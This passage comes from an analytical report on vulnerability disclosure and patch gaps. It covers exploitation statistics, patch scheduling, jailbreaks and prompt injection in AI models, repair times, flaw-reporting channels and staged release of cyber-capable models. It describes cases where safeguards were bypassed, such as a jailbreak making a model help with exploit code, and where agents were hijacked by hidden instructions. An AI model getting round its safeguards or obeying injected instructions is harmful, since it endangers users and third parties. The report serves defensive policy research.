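| 1–2 years after | 56 | 11% |
| 2–4 years after | 37 | 7% |
| More than 4 years after | 55 | 11% |

VulnCheck's median was 80 days, down from 120 in 2025. It is so far from Mandiant's −7 partly because Mandiant's figure is a mean. VulnCheck also counts from the day a flaw is published, which *State of Exploitation 2026* (Garrity, 2026) uses as a stand-in for the day defenders learn of it. The samples differ too, with a third of VulnCheck's flaws found in software for managing websites, many of them in small WordPress add-ons.

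Attackers did not speed up by every measure. The share of flaws attacked on or before the day of publication fell from 29 to 23 per cent. About 200 flaws published in the first half of 2026 came under attack within a month, about as many as in earlier half-years, although the number of published flaws had grown by 45 per cent in six months.

The ratio of exploited to published flaws is falling because researchers, with AI's help, are publishing flaws faster than attackers are exploiting them. The number of exploited flaws still rose by 10 per cent, so the falling ratio doesn't mean that users are safer. A defender who knew which flaws would be exploited would have had about 19 a week to worry about instead of roughly 1,400. Real defenders can't know this in advance, so the extra publications add to their work even if attackers ignore nearly all of them.

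Counting attack programs instead of attacks would give a more alarming but less reliable picture. VulnCheck (2026) tracked more than 14,400 attack programs for flaws published in 2025. Much of the growth in their number came from AI-generated code, some of which didn't work.

### Google's study of 2025 and 2026

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) compares the flaws published from January 2025 to August 2026 with those that attackers used. Monthly publications rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August. *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026) reports that Google saw attacks on 141 flaws in those eight months, compared with 127 in all of 2025. That was 0.23 per cent of the flaws published in 2026. VulnCheck's ratio is six times higher, partly because it includes older flaws that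 attackers have recently started using.

The study is a better guide to the patch gap than time-to-exploit because it separates attacks before the fix from those after it. *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (Mascellino, 2026) gives the monthly averages in the first two rows below, and the third row is the difference between them.

| Exploited flaws per month | 2025 | January–August 2026 |
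|---|---|---|
| All | 10.5 | 18 |
| Attacked before a fix existed | 8 | 11 |
| Attacked only afterwards | 2.5 | 7 |

Attacks on already fixed flaws nearly tripled, accounting for 60 per cent of the total increase. In August, attackers exploited 22 flaws before a fix, which explains about half of the rise in the middle row. If the shift toward attacking already fixed flaws continues, the mean time-to-exploit could rise in 2026 even as the patch gap becomes more dangerous, because more of the flaws in the average will have positive values.

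Google says it "is possible" that attackers are using AI to analyse patches and announcements. A simpler partial explanation is that developers published twice as many flaws in August as in January, which gave attackers more fixes to study. To separate the two explanations, analysts would need to know how long attackers took to exploit each fixed flaw. AI should shorten that time, whereas a larger supply of fixes would increase the number of attacks without making each one faster.

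Google found that half of the flaws AI had probably discovered let an attacker run programs on the victim's computer, compared with 26 per cent of other flaws. It thinks this is largely because researchers direct AI agents at critical software. Public records undercount AI's discoveries because they have no standard label for them and because cloud companies often fix flaws on their own servers without publishing anything. VulnCheck found that attackers had used 14 of 1,061 AI-discovered flaws, or 1.3 per cent, about the same share as for all flaws.

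In one of Google's examples, an AI agent from the company Hacktron found a serious flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. One group of attackers was exploiting it within four days of the flaw's publication, and five more groups were within seven, so a customer who took a week to install the fix could have been attacked by all six.

### How long installation takes

Recent evidence on installation is weaker than the evidence on attacks. Murphy and Stone cite a UK government finding that only 32 per cent of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks. This figure doesn't measure how quickly businesses install updates, since those without such a policy may still update automatically and those with one may ignore it. But if a business has no policy at all, any delay is more likely to be caused by slowness than by procedure.

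The Cloud Security Alliance's *Mean Time to Breach* cites a 2026 report by Automox, which sells software for managing updates. Half of the organisations in that report either took five days or more to patch or couldn't say how long they took. Because that figure combines the two answers, it doesn't show how many were slow. An average for a whole organisation is also a poor guide to how quickly it patches the few servers that outsiders can reach.

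A US government directive, BOD 26-04, recommends patching in as little as three days in some cases, such as when a flaw is already under attack or is on a system exposed to the internet. Three days would have been soon enough to stop most of the BeyondTrust attackers, but not those who went after marimo and Langflow within a day.

### Monthly patch days

Microsoft publishes most of its fixes on the second Tuesday of each month, so customers can have staff ready and test all the updates together. If a round of testing takes two days regardless of how many fixes it covers, testing eight fixes together takes two days of work instead of 16. A predictable date may therefore shorten the time to installation.

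The risk of holding a fix for a scheduled release date depends on whether outsiders can see the fix during the wait. Microsoft's code is private, so the wait prolongs the embargo but not the patch gap. In an open-source project that develops its fixes in public, the same wait gives attackers up to a month to study a fix that users don't have yet.

Two sensible schedules can also combine to delay a fix. Suppose a customer allows updates only on the second Sunday of the month. In about five months out of seven, that Sunday falls two days before patch day, the second Tuesday, so the customer waits 26 or 33 days for the next permitted Sunday. In the other months the wait is five days. If the customer allowed updates on the Sunday after patch day instead, the wait would always be five days.

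An attacker who knows of a secret flaw might time its use by the vendor's calendar. Say a vendor publishes every 28 days and needs 10 days to prepare a fix. If it discovers the attack 18 days after a patch day, the fix is ready for the next one and customers wait 10 days. If it discovers the attack a day later, the fix misses that date and customers wait 37 days. The attacker's best moment is therefore just after the cut-off for the next release. An attack discovered the day after patch day would leave customers waiting 27 days. But the vendor can break its schedule in an emergency, as Microsoft did with SharePoint when it began releasing the stronger patches 12 days after the July patch day.

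There is little evidence that attacks cluster on the day after Microsoft's monthly patch day, which security staff have long called "Exploit Wednesday". VulnCheck groups the delays it measures by type of software, not by patch day, and the half-year it covers contains only six patch days. The first known attacks on SharePoint came the day before a patch day. Mass attempts to exploit PHP closely followed the release of its fix, but that was an emergency release, so the attackers were reacting to the fix and not to a calendar.

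A cluster of attacks after patch days would be ambiguous in the same way. Attackers who learn of flaws from fixes will strike soon after a release on any day. Flaws that attackers already knew about would be a better test, because those attackers learn nothing new from the patch. If the first attacks on such flaws clustered at the same point in Microsoft's monthly patch cycle, but were spread evenly for vendors that publish on irregular dates, the schedule would be the likely cause.

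## When the flaw is in an AI model

A customer who installs a good software patch is safe from the flaw it fixes, but flaws in AI models often can't be fixed so definitively. In a *jailbreak*, the user is the attacker and arranges requests so that a model gives help its safeguards should block. In a *prompt injection*, the user is the victim of an instruction hidden in something the model reads, such as an email or a web page. An agent, a model that can take actions for its user, may then follow that instruction. Whether the user is the attacker or the victim affects who will want a fix and who will install it.

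### Fixes that block most attempts

A programmer can often fix a software flaw by changing a few lines of code, but a jailbreak has no faulty line to change because the model learned its behaviour from data. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues note in *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) that for over a decade researchers have studied images altered to fool AI classifiers, with little progress on defending against them. Developers can train a model to refuse more reliably, or add a *safety classifier*, a smaller model that checks requests and answers, but neither stops every jailbreak. Anthropic concedes in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks.

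Repair is therefore a matter of degree. In June 2026 Anthropic trained a new classifier against a jailbreak of its model Claude Fable 5. The classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases, but it also blocks more harmless requests during routine programming.

How much protection a safeguard gives by blocking 99 per cent of attempts depends on what the attacker needs. Someone who wants a single answer, and whose attempts succeed or fail independently, has an even chance of getting it within 69 attempts, unless the developer closes the account first. A long operation is much harder to complete. OpenAI writes in its safety documentation for GPT-5.6 that a serious cyberattack takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model. If a jailbreak works 90 per cent of the time and the attack needs 50 successes in a row, the chance of completing it is about 0.5 per cent.

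A partial fix reduces the exposure without ending it. The remaining exposure is not a procedural window, because no rule is delaying a better fix that already exists. Software has a few flaws like this too. Sinha and colleagues cite Spectre, a class of weaknesses in modern processors, for which the industry blocks particular attacks and adds other layers of defence. They suggest treating an unfixable weakness in a model as a class, and each working attack as a separate flaw. Each attack then has its own report, repair and window, so new attacks keep opening new windows.

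### When several companies share a flaw

Models with similar training data or designs often share flaws, so one jailbreak may work on several companies' products. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on disclosure policy, calls jailbreaks that work across many requests "coordination problems, not single-vendor bugs". PHP's distributors dealt with a similar problem by agreeing on a common release date.

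AI companies have less need than software vendors to release their fixes on the same date. If an AI company adds a classifier on its own servers, outsiders get no code to compare with the old version. They may notice that a certain prompt has stopped working, but only if they already had the prompt. Each company can therefore deploy its fix as soon as the fix is ready, and only publication has to wait for the slowest company. This makes the window shorter than in a software embargo, provided all the companies know about the flaw.

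Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers share flaw reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same flaw. The person who found the flaw may not be free to tell the competitors either. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) describe the programmes in which OpenAI and Anthropic pay for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Participants must sign a confidentiality agreement. Anthropic's agreement forbids them to disclose even repaired jailbreaks outside the programme without the company's consent, and OpenAI's covers all prompts and findings.

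It is unclear whether the confidentiality agreement lets a participant warn a second company whose model has the same flaw. If it does not, it holds back that company's response. Unlike an ordinary embargo, the agreement has no end date, so this procedural window could stay open indefinitely. Anthropic's newer, unpaid programme for cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5 avoids this problem. It requires no confidentiality agreement and explicitly lets researchers report the same jailbreak to other companies.

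### Hosted models and downloaded copies

A hosted model runs on servers that the developer or a cloud company controls, so the developer can change it for all users at once. This almost removes the patch gap, though small gaps can remain where several platforms offer the same model. For example, Fable 5 returned from a suspension first on Anthropic's own services, and Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds were to follow as quickly as possible.

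A developer can also withdraw a hosted model before a fix exists. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Researchers at Amazon found a way to get past its safeguards and make it identify software flaws, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit one. On 12 June, after learning of their report, the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone until 1 July.

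Anyone else who knew of the jailbreak therefore had about three days to use it. They would probably have gained little, since Anthropic reports that several less capable models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration. The suspension did more harm, because it also covered Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards that selected partners were using to defend their systems. Some US organisations regained access only after the government approved it on 26 June, two weeks later.

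Downloaded copies of an open-weight model are out of the developer's reach, and the consequences depend on whether the user is the attacker or the victim:

| | Jailbreak | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | The developer repairs it for everyone; almost no patch gap | The same |
| Open-weight model | The attacker keeps the old copy; the gap never closes | The user can install a new version or a filter; the gap lasts until then |

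A criminal using an open-weight model has no reason to install a better-protected version, so *r* in the exposure formula never arrives. This permanent gap is not a procedural window, because no procedure causes it. Anyone with a copy of the model can also retrain it to remove its safeguards, which makes a jailbreak less valuable to an attacker than it is against a hosted model. For prompt injection, an open-weight model behaves like ordinary software, and its users can be just as slow to update.

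Hosted repair also makes attacks harder to time. Outsiders usually can't see when somebody reported a jailbreak or when the fix will arrive, and there is no equivalent of Microsoft's patch day. The person who found the flaw and the staff who receive the report do know that the window is open, but published cases give no sign that any of them used this knowledge. For instance, researchers at the security company Radware found a flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research tool that put users' Gmail data at risk, but had no evidence that attackers had exploited it before OpenAI fixed it, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Fixed ChatGPT Security Flaw That Put Gmail Data at Risk* (2025).

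### How quickly developers respond

If no model can resist every jailbreak, a developer might do better to focus on fixing each one quickly. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a developer could block a whole family of jailbreaks after seeing only a few examples. The researchers tried six known families on GPT-4o and two smaller open-weight models. They had a language model write 1,000 attempts similar to the observed examples for each family, and used these as training material for five defences. They then tested each defence on new attacks of the same kind, on altered attacks it had not seen, and on harmless requests from real users.

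The best defence was to retrain the classifier that checks incoming requests. Retraining it on one example from each family of attacks cut the success rate of attacks of the same kind by 99.6 per cent and that of altered attacks by 93.6 per cent, while only slightly increasing refusals of harmless requests.

These results show that a repair may need only a few examples, but they don't measure how long it takes. Peng and colleagues also assumed that the developer could recognise a successful jailbreak afterwards, and they chose the altered attacks in advance, whereas a real attacker could keep adjusting an attack until it worked.

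Evidence on repair times comes from a few cases with known dates. Burges Salmon, a law firm, describes two flaws in ChatGPT Agent that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found in 2025. Aurascape, a security company, announced another flaw in the same product. In the slowest case, Barton-Cooper himself sent SpaceXAI, the developer formerly called xAI, a jailbreak that worked across many kinds of request, along with redacted evidence that it had produced instructions for a chemical weapon.

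| Flaw | Reported | Response |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Agent (CAISI) | 2025 | Fixed within one business day |
| ChatGPT Agent (Aurascape) | 4 August 2025 | Confirmed the same day, fixed within two weeks |
| Claude Fable 5 (Amazon) | By 12 June 2026 | New classifier announced on 30 June |
| SpaceXAI's model (Barton-Cooper) | October 2025 | Automated reply only |

The one-day fix may be weak evidence of how long it takes to repair a model. CAISI's attack, which worked about half the time, combined ordinary software flaws with a hijacking of the agent. Fixing the software would have stopped the attack even if the model still obeyed hidden instructions. Abdullahi's *OpenAI Steps Up Security For ChatGPT Atlas* reports that OpenAI has since warned that such instructions can influence an agent "even when safeguards are in place". The Fable 5 figure isn't purely repair time either, because Anthropic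 was also negotiating with the government.

These cases aren't typical either. CAISI had a working relationship with OpenAI. Aurascape sells protection for AI tools, so it had a commercial reason to publicise its success, while most people whose reports go unanswered don't publicise that.

Official testers provide better evidence of how soon a repaired model fails again. The Decoder reports that the UK AI Security Institute took six hours to develop a jailbreak of GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cybersecurity request in the test. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking the final version.

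OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 more heavily before its release in July 2026. Its automated search for jailbreaks used more than 700,000 hours of processor time. With the best jailbreak it found, the model solved 10 per cent of a set of hacking tasks at first, and none after further repairs. Four private organisations also tested the model for over a month, and OpenAI says it dealt with all their findings before launch. Yet the institute found broadly effective jailbreaks in every round of its own testing, often within hours. OpenAI worked to block the jailbreaks the institute reported, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones. The institute's testers had help that criminals lack, including live information on how the classifiers labelled each request, so an outsider would probably need longer.

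Jailbreaks are becoming harder to find. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in the company's cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes two models released six months apart, one of which took experts 40 times as much effort to jailbreak as the other for certain kinds of request. The institute still found weaknesses in every system it tested.

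A simple calculation shows how the difficulty of finding jailbreaks and the speed of repair combine. Suppose attackers start looking for a new jailbreak as soon as the old one stops working. They need *f* hours to find one, and the developer then needs *d* hours to notice and block it. Attackers have a working jailbreak for a share *d*/(*f* + *d*) of the time:

| Hours to find (*f*) | Hours to notice and block (*d*) | Share of time exposed |
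|---|---|---|
| 6 | 24 | 80% |
| 6 | 6 | 50% |
| 240 | 24 | 9% |
| 240 | 720 | 75% |

In the third row, jailbreaks are 40 times harder to find, which helps far more than cutting the repair time to six hours. But most of that gain is lost in the last row, where attackers use their jailbreak quietly and the developer takes 30 days to notice and block it. Fast repair helps little until the developer knows about the jailbreak.

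### Finding someone to tell

Many AI companies give outsiders no way to report flaws. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) searched for the flaw-reporting policies of 264 AI vendors drawn from lists kept by the market analyst Gartner. Of these vendors, 36 per cent had no public reporting channel, 40 per cent ran a programme that paid for reports, 16 per cent had a policy without payment, and the remaining 8 per cent offered little more than a contact address. Among companies that make the underlying models, only 8 per cent had no channel.

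Even a company with a reporting channel may not accept reports of flaws in its AI model. Only 48 of the vendors, or 18 per cent, mentioned AI flaws. Of the 14 that took a position on prompt injection, 10 accepted reports of it, but only 3 of the 11 that took a position on jailbreaks accepted those. Google said it did not accept them because a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and may be impossible to prevent completely. That makes sense for a chatbot tricked into being rude, but one tricked into helping with a weapon could help harm people outside the session.

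Among vendors with policies, 65 per cent of those that covered AI flaws made some commitment about response times, compared with 31 per cent of the rest. About a quarter of all 264 vendors made such a commitment. The commitments ranged from a reply within 90 days to one "as soon as possible". Piao and colleagues studied what companies promised, so their figures don't show how quickly anyone replied.

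The position had improved only in places by August 2026, when Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI still excluded jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes. Google relies on feedback buttons inside its products, but when Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried them, they got no acknowledgement and the forms had no place to explain how a jailbreak worked. They suspect that some companies avoid acknowledging reports because a written record of a known danger could help someone sue the company. This motive is plausible, but they offer no direct evidence that it explains any particular failure to respond. Both also have a stake in the matter, since Barton-Cooper's report went unanswered and Gleave runs an organisation that tests models for developers.

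Exposure lasts longer when there is no reporting channel, but that is a missing procedure, not a procedural window. Researchers most often propose a shared system as the remedy. Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI’s Flaws* (2025) describes three proposals that Shayne Longpre of MIT and co-authors made that year: a standard report form, legal protection for people who test models in good faith, and a centre to pass reports to every affected company and track the repairs. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) suggests that companies and agencies could subscribe to such a centre by topic, so that Meta, for example, would receive every report about its Llama 3.3 model.

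FLARE-AI is an attempt to build part of this. To design it, Longpre and colleagues compared 12 existing reporting systems and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, some of whom tried early versions using flaws they had found themselves. They identified five problems:

- Researchers often didn't know that a channel existed.
- Each system accepted different kinds of flaw and classified them differently.
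- Forms ranged from 7 to 53 fields, yet most failed to ask for details a developer needs, such as the model's version and how the user reached it.
- Recipients seldom passed reports on.
- Few systems warned people about material that is illegal even to possess, such as sexual images of children.

Only two of the forms included a question about whether the flaw was already public or soon would be, although recipients said they needed this information to decide what to deal with first. Without it, a developer can't tell how long it has before other people learn of the flaw.

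FLARE-AI requires answers to only six questions, asks others where relevant, and can send one report to many recipients. It should shorten the wait before the second and third companies hear of a shared flaw, though nobody has yet measured whether it does. Only a few organisations had agreed to receive its reports when it launched in July 2026 (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026, *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*). Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that a central store of unrepaired flaws would attract attackers, and FLARE-AI keeps no copies by default. The recipients do keep copies, however, and any of them could leak, so wider distribution carries the same risk as a large embargo.

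### Publishing a flaw that has no complete fix

The usual argument for an embargo is that users will be safer once the fix is out. If there will never be a complete fix, it is less obvious what disclosure should wait for.

People who favour publication argue that secrecy protects nobody for long. Official testers find new jailbreaks in hours. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite research by one of them that found tens to hundreds of broadly effective jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple techniques that were already public. Secrecy also has its usual drawbacks, since customers can't take precautions and the company feels less pressure to act.

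But most criminals may still be unable to find a jailbreak that experts can find in hours. Exploiting a software flaw often takes skill, whereas many jailbreaks are text that anyone can paste. Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who want more openness, agree that a powerful jailbreak isn't safe to post before the developer has blocked it. They cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking. With a hosted model, the jailbreak may also need to stay secret for only a few days.

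The argument against publishing an attack is that many people could then use it, and that altered versions will still work after the original is blocked. Sinha and colleagues therefore suggest that flaws without a fix may need longer disclosure timelines, especially in open-weight models. But the copies of an open-weight model will be the same in a year, so a longer wait helps only if the people at risk can strengthen other defences in the meantime.

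Publication also helps defenders. In Peng and colleagues' experiments, one example of each type was enough to block most similar attacks, so publishing a jailbreak would let every company train its classifier on it. Sharing the example privately would help defenders nearly as much without giving it to attackers, but only if companies actually do so.

Several researchers would publish part of the information. *Unvalidated Trust* (2025) separates a public set of methods, results and cleaned-up prompts from a restricted set of full transcripts for the affected companies and reviewers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would keep full prompts and harmful answers confidential. Researchers could tell governments and other affected companies about a flaw, and describe it to the public in general terms after a repair or a set period. But a general description may be enough for an attacker with a capable model,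 as a vague tip about PHP was for Chainguard.

Secrecy may also slow the repair. Anthropic has drafted a scale that grades cybersecurity jailbreaks from 0 to 4, and it plans to match the urgency of its response to the grade. The grade depends on how much the jailbreak adds to an attacker's abilities, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily an attacker can discover it. A jailbreak that is already public gets the top score for discoverability, while one kept confidential by a trusted researcher gets zero. A discreet researcher could therefore wait longer for a repair than one who posts the same jailbreak online. Anthropic can raise a grade, for instance when no repair is likely soon, but the researcher can't count on that.

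An agreed publication date would give the discreet researcher some of the same leverage. It makes most sense for hosted models, where the developer can act before the date arrives. It won't get copies of an open-weight model repaired if attackers already have them. For those, the decision to publish depends on whether a description would help potential victims more than it would help attackers who don't yet know the technique.

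## Staged release of powerful models

A developer can't recall an open-weight model or make a hosted one fully resistant to jailbreaks, so it matters who gets a powerful model first. In a staged release of a model that is good at finding software flaws, the first users are usually defenders, who can repair their systems before attackers get the same help. But defenders the developer didn't select also have to wait, and they face a procedural window if an attacker can already harm them in a way the model would have helped prevent.

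### From GPT-2 to Project Glasswing

OpenAI feared that GPT-2 would make it cheap to mass-produce misleading text, so in February 2019 it published only the smallest of four versions, with 124 million parameters. Larger versions followed in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November. OpenAI gave some research groups larger versions early so they could study how people might misuse them. The nine months gave OpenAI time to look for misuse, but there were no particular flaws to repair.

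Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which began on 7 April 2026, gave defenders a more definite task. Its first members were to use Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix flaws in their own software before attackers had a similar model. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* names 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and reports that more than 40 other organisations received access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in free use of the model.

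The timetable below draws on Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), mythos.one's *How to Use Claude Mythos* and *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026). The GLM-5.3 download date comes from Blanco's *GLM-5.3* (2026).

| 2026 | Model | Who got access |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Mythos Preview | About 50 organisations |
| 2 June | Mythos Preview | About 150 more, in over 15 countries |
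| 9 June | Fable 5 | The public, with safeguards |
| 9 June | Mythos 5 | Selected partners, with fewer safeguards |
| 14 August | GLM-5.3 | Trusted partners of Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer |
| 1 September | Fable 5.1 | The public, with safeguards |
| 1 September | Mythos 5.1 | Vetted organisations, with fewer safeguards |
| By early September | GLM-5.3 | Anyone, as a download |

Mythos Preview has stayed restricted, while the public got its successors. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model, but Fable refuses high-risk cybersecurity requests or passes them to a weaker model. The stages of release now differ in what users may ask as well as when they get access. Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that in October Anthropic merged Glasswing with another programme for vetted users and set up three levels of access.

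OpenAI also bases access on who the user is. Vetted users in its Trusted Access for Cyber programme get GPT-5.5 with different safeguards, and the PHP audit relied on security models that OpenAI doesn't offer to the public. One of these may be "gpt-5.5-cyber-preview". CIRCL's *Vulnerability Credits* lists four security advisories that credit this model with finding a flaw. In June 2026 OpenAI announced Project Daybreak, in which partners use its models to find and fix flaws.

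### A race between attacker and defender

Landolt and colleagues use game theory to work out when a head start for defenders helps and how long it should last. In their game, a developer has a new model and announces how many rounds it will keep the model from the attacker. The game lasts 48 rounds of one week each. If the head start is zero, both sides get the new model immediately. If it is longer, the defender gets the new model immediately and the attacker has only the previous model until the head start ends. The developer can also withhold the new model from both sides for all 48 rounds, which Landolt and colleagues call an embargo.

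The attacker and the defender then race to deal with the same flaws. Each can attempt one step on one flaw per round, and the chance of success depends on the model they are using:

| Step | Who takes it | Chance with Claude Opus 4.6 | Chance with Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the flaw | Both | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| Write an exploit | Attacker | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| Derive an exploit from a released patch | Attacker | 0.17 | 0.29 |
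| Write a patch | Defender | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| Test the patch | Defender | 0.29 | 0.37 |
| Release the patch | Defender | 1 | 1 |

An attacker with a working exploit can use it in every remaining round. Each use does 1 unit of damage until the defender releases a patch. After that, users patch 11 per cent of systems a week, so the damage from each use falls to zero after about nine weeks. Landolt and colleagues took that rate from an industry report in which software companies needed 63 days on average to fix a flaw.

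A step that succeeds with probability *p* each round takes 1/*p* rounds on average. If both sides have Mythos Preview, the attacker needs 1/0.31 + 1/0.26, or about 7.1 rounds, to find the flaw and write an exploit. The defender needs 1/0.31 + 1/0.31 + 1/0.37 + 1, or about 10.2 rounds, to find the flaw and write, test and release a patch. An attacker with only Opus 4.6 needs 1/0.22 + 1/0.14, or about 11.7 rounds.

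| Policy | Attacker ready after | Patch released after | Defender's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both have the older model (embargo) | 11.7 rounds | 13.2 rounds | −1.5 |
| Both have the newer model (public release) | 7.1 rounds | 10.2 rounds | −3.1 |
| Only the defender has the newer model (head start) | 11.7 rounds | 10.2 rounds | +1.5 |

The defender does worse against the attacker when both have a better model. By the same arithmetic, the defender would have been 4.6 rounds ahead if both had used GPT-4o and 0.8 rounds behind if both had used Claude Opus 4.5. Landolt and colleagues attribute the defender's disadvantage to the number of steps a patch requires, but their estimates suggest another cause. Mythos Preview is 6.5 times as likely as GPT-4o to succeed at writing an exploit in a given round, but only about 3.4 times as likely to succeed at writing a patch.

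These averages leave out the attacker's option of learning from the patch, and they don't show which of several flaws each side should work on. Landolt and colleagues therefore solve the whole game backwards. They find the best choices for every possible position in the last round, use those results to find the best choices in the round before, and continue back to the start. The attacker tries to do as much damage as possible, and the defender tries to prevent it.

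With two flaws, a public release of Mythos Preview gives an attack frequency (how often the attacker strikes) of 0.34. The best head start, 24 rounds, lowers this to 0.27. It also lowers the defender's expected loss, which includes a small penalty for the defender's own work, from 13.22 to 9.74.

The best head start is no longer than 24 rounds because the developer loses business while it waits. Landolt and colleagues set this cost at 0.05 a round, so a 24-round head start costs the developer 1.2. It reduces the defender's loss by 3.48, to 9.74. The loss would still be 9.47 if the attacker never got the new model, so another 24 rounds would cost the developer a further 1.2 and reduce the defender's loss by at most 0.27.

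### How far to trust the 24 weeks

The figure of 24 weeks depends heavily on how many flaws are in the game. With one flaw instead of two, the best head start is 12 weeks. The game allows at most three, because more would make the calculation too large. By November 2026, Anthropic had reported an average of 7.5 flaws to each open-source project it contacted. A maintainer fixing them one at a time might need much longer than 24 weeks, while a large company could assign many people to them at once. The cost of delay is also a guess, since developers don't publish it. Landolt and colleagues say the game identifies a good strategy but not a precise duration.

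The success rates are estimates too. Landolt and colleagues gave test results for each AI model to a panel of five simulated experts, including a malware analyst and a compliance officer. They asked the panel to estimate the chance of success at each step. To allow for error, they drew 150 sets of rates from the range of the panel's answers and solved a one-flaw version of the game for each. A head start of some length was best in 95 per cent of the draws for Mythos Preview, and in at least 80 per cent for each of three earlier model releases.

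But all five experts were the same language model, GPT-5.1, playing different roles. They probably make many of the same mistakes, so the spread of their answers understates how wrong the rates could be. Timing real teams as they find and fix flaws with each model would be better.

Patch-writing deserves the closest check because it and patch-testing affected the results most. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, in *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, asked GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to repair six serious and complex flaws. The models seldom closed every known route of attack without also changing how the program behaved. Some patches passed the tests but left the underlying mistake in place, whereas in the game a patch that passes its test always works.

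If the chance of writing a good patch each round were below 0.21 instead of 0.31, the defender's average lead would disappear even with a head start. A public release would still be worse, leaving the defender more than four rounds further behind. Mierczuk and colleagues chose hard flaws and didn't test Mythos Preview, so their results don't show that 0.31 is wrong for ordinary flaws.

Landolt and colleagues also assume that no attacker can use the new model before the head start ends, but an attacker might steal a partner's password or bribe an employee. If the attacker had a one-in-three chance of having the new model from the start, the defender's average lead in the example would fall to zero. Adding partners raises this risk. Suppose each organisation has a 1 in 1,000 chance each week of letting an outsider in. A programme with 50 members would then have about a 30 per cent chance of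 getting through 24 weeks without a breach, and one with 200 members would have less than a 1 per cent chance. Such a breach is easier to contain than a leaked secret, though, because the developer can close the account once it notices.

Finally, the defender in the game can see exactly how far the attacker has got with each flaw. A real defender with two flaws to fix wouldn't know which one the attacker was about to use. Landolt and colleagues accept that this makes the defender too strong, but argue that a head start would still help because the benefit comes from having the better model. This is plausible, but they haven't shown it in a game where the attacker's progress is hidden.

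### What Project Glasswing has fixed

The best result so far is the 271 Firefox flaws that Mozilla fixed with Mythos Preview's help. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier in the year, Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in two weeks. The newer model found about 12 times as many, but some of the difference may come from a longer or more thorough search. Mozilla is also well placed to use a head start, because it writes the browser, employs people to fix it and can send updates directly to users.

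Open-source projects have had more trouble keeping up. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count of the flaws its models find in open-source software:

| Stage, as of 2 November 2026 | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
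| Patched | 629 |

In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Patrick Garrity gives a lower count of 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger. Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) adds that another 4,866 had been reported to maintainers but not marked as fixed. According to KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), the counts differ because the 629 include every flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, while the 217 include only those with the status "fixed" in the ledger. The higher figure is probably closer to the truth, but it is still only 12 per cent of the flaws reported.

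Both figures leave out the flaws that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco fixed in their own software, and outsiders can't count those. By early June, Glasswing's partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. If the partners fixed most of these, the open-source figures greatly understate how much good Glasswing has done.

The backlog of unpatched flaws in open-source software is growing. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws and knew of 97 patches (Coopersmith, 2026, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*). Between then and November, it reported about 149 flaws a week while maintainers patched about 23. The number of reported flaws without a known patch rose from about 1,500 to nearly 4,500. At that pace, maintainers would need almost four years to clear the backlog even if Anthropic sent no more reports, although some reports are mistaken and need no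 patch.

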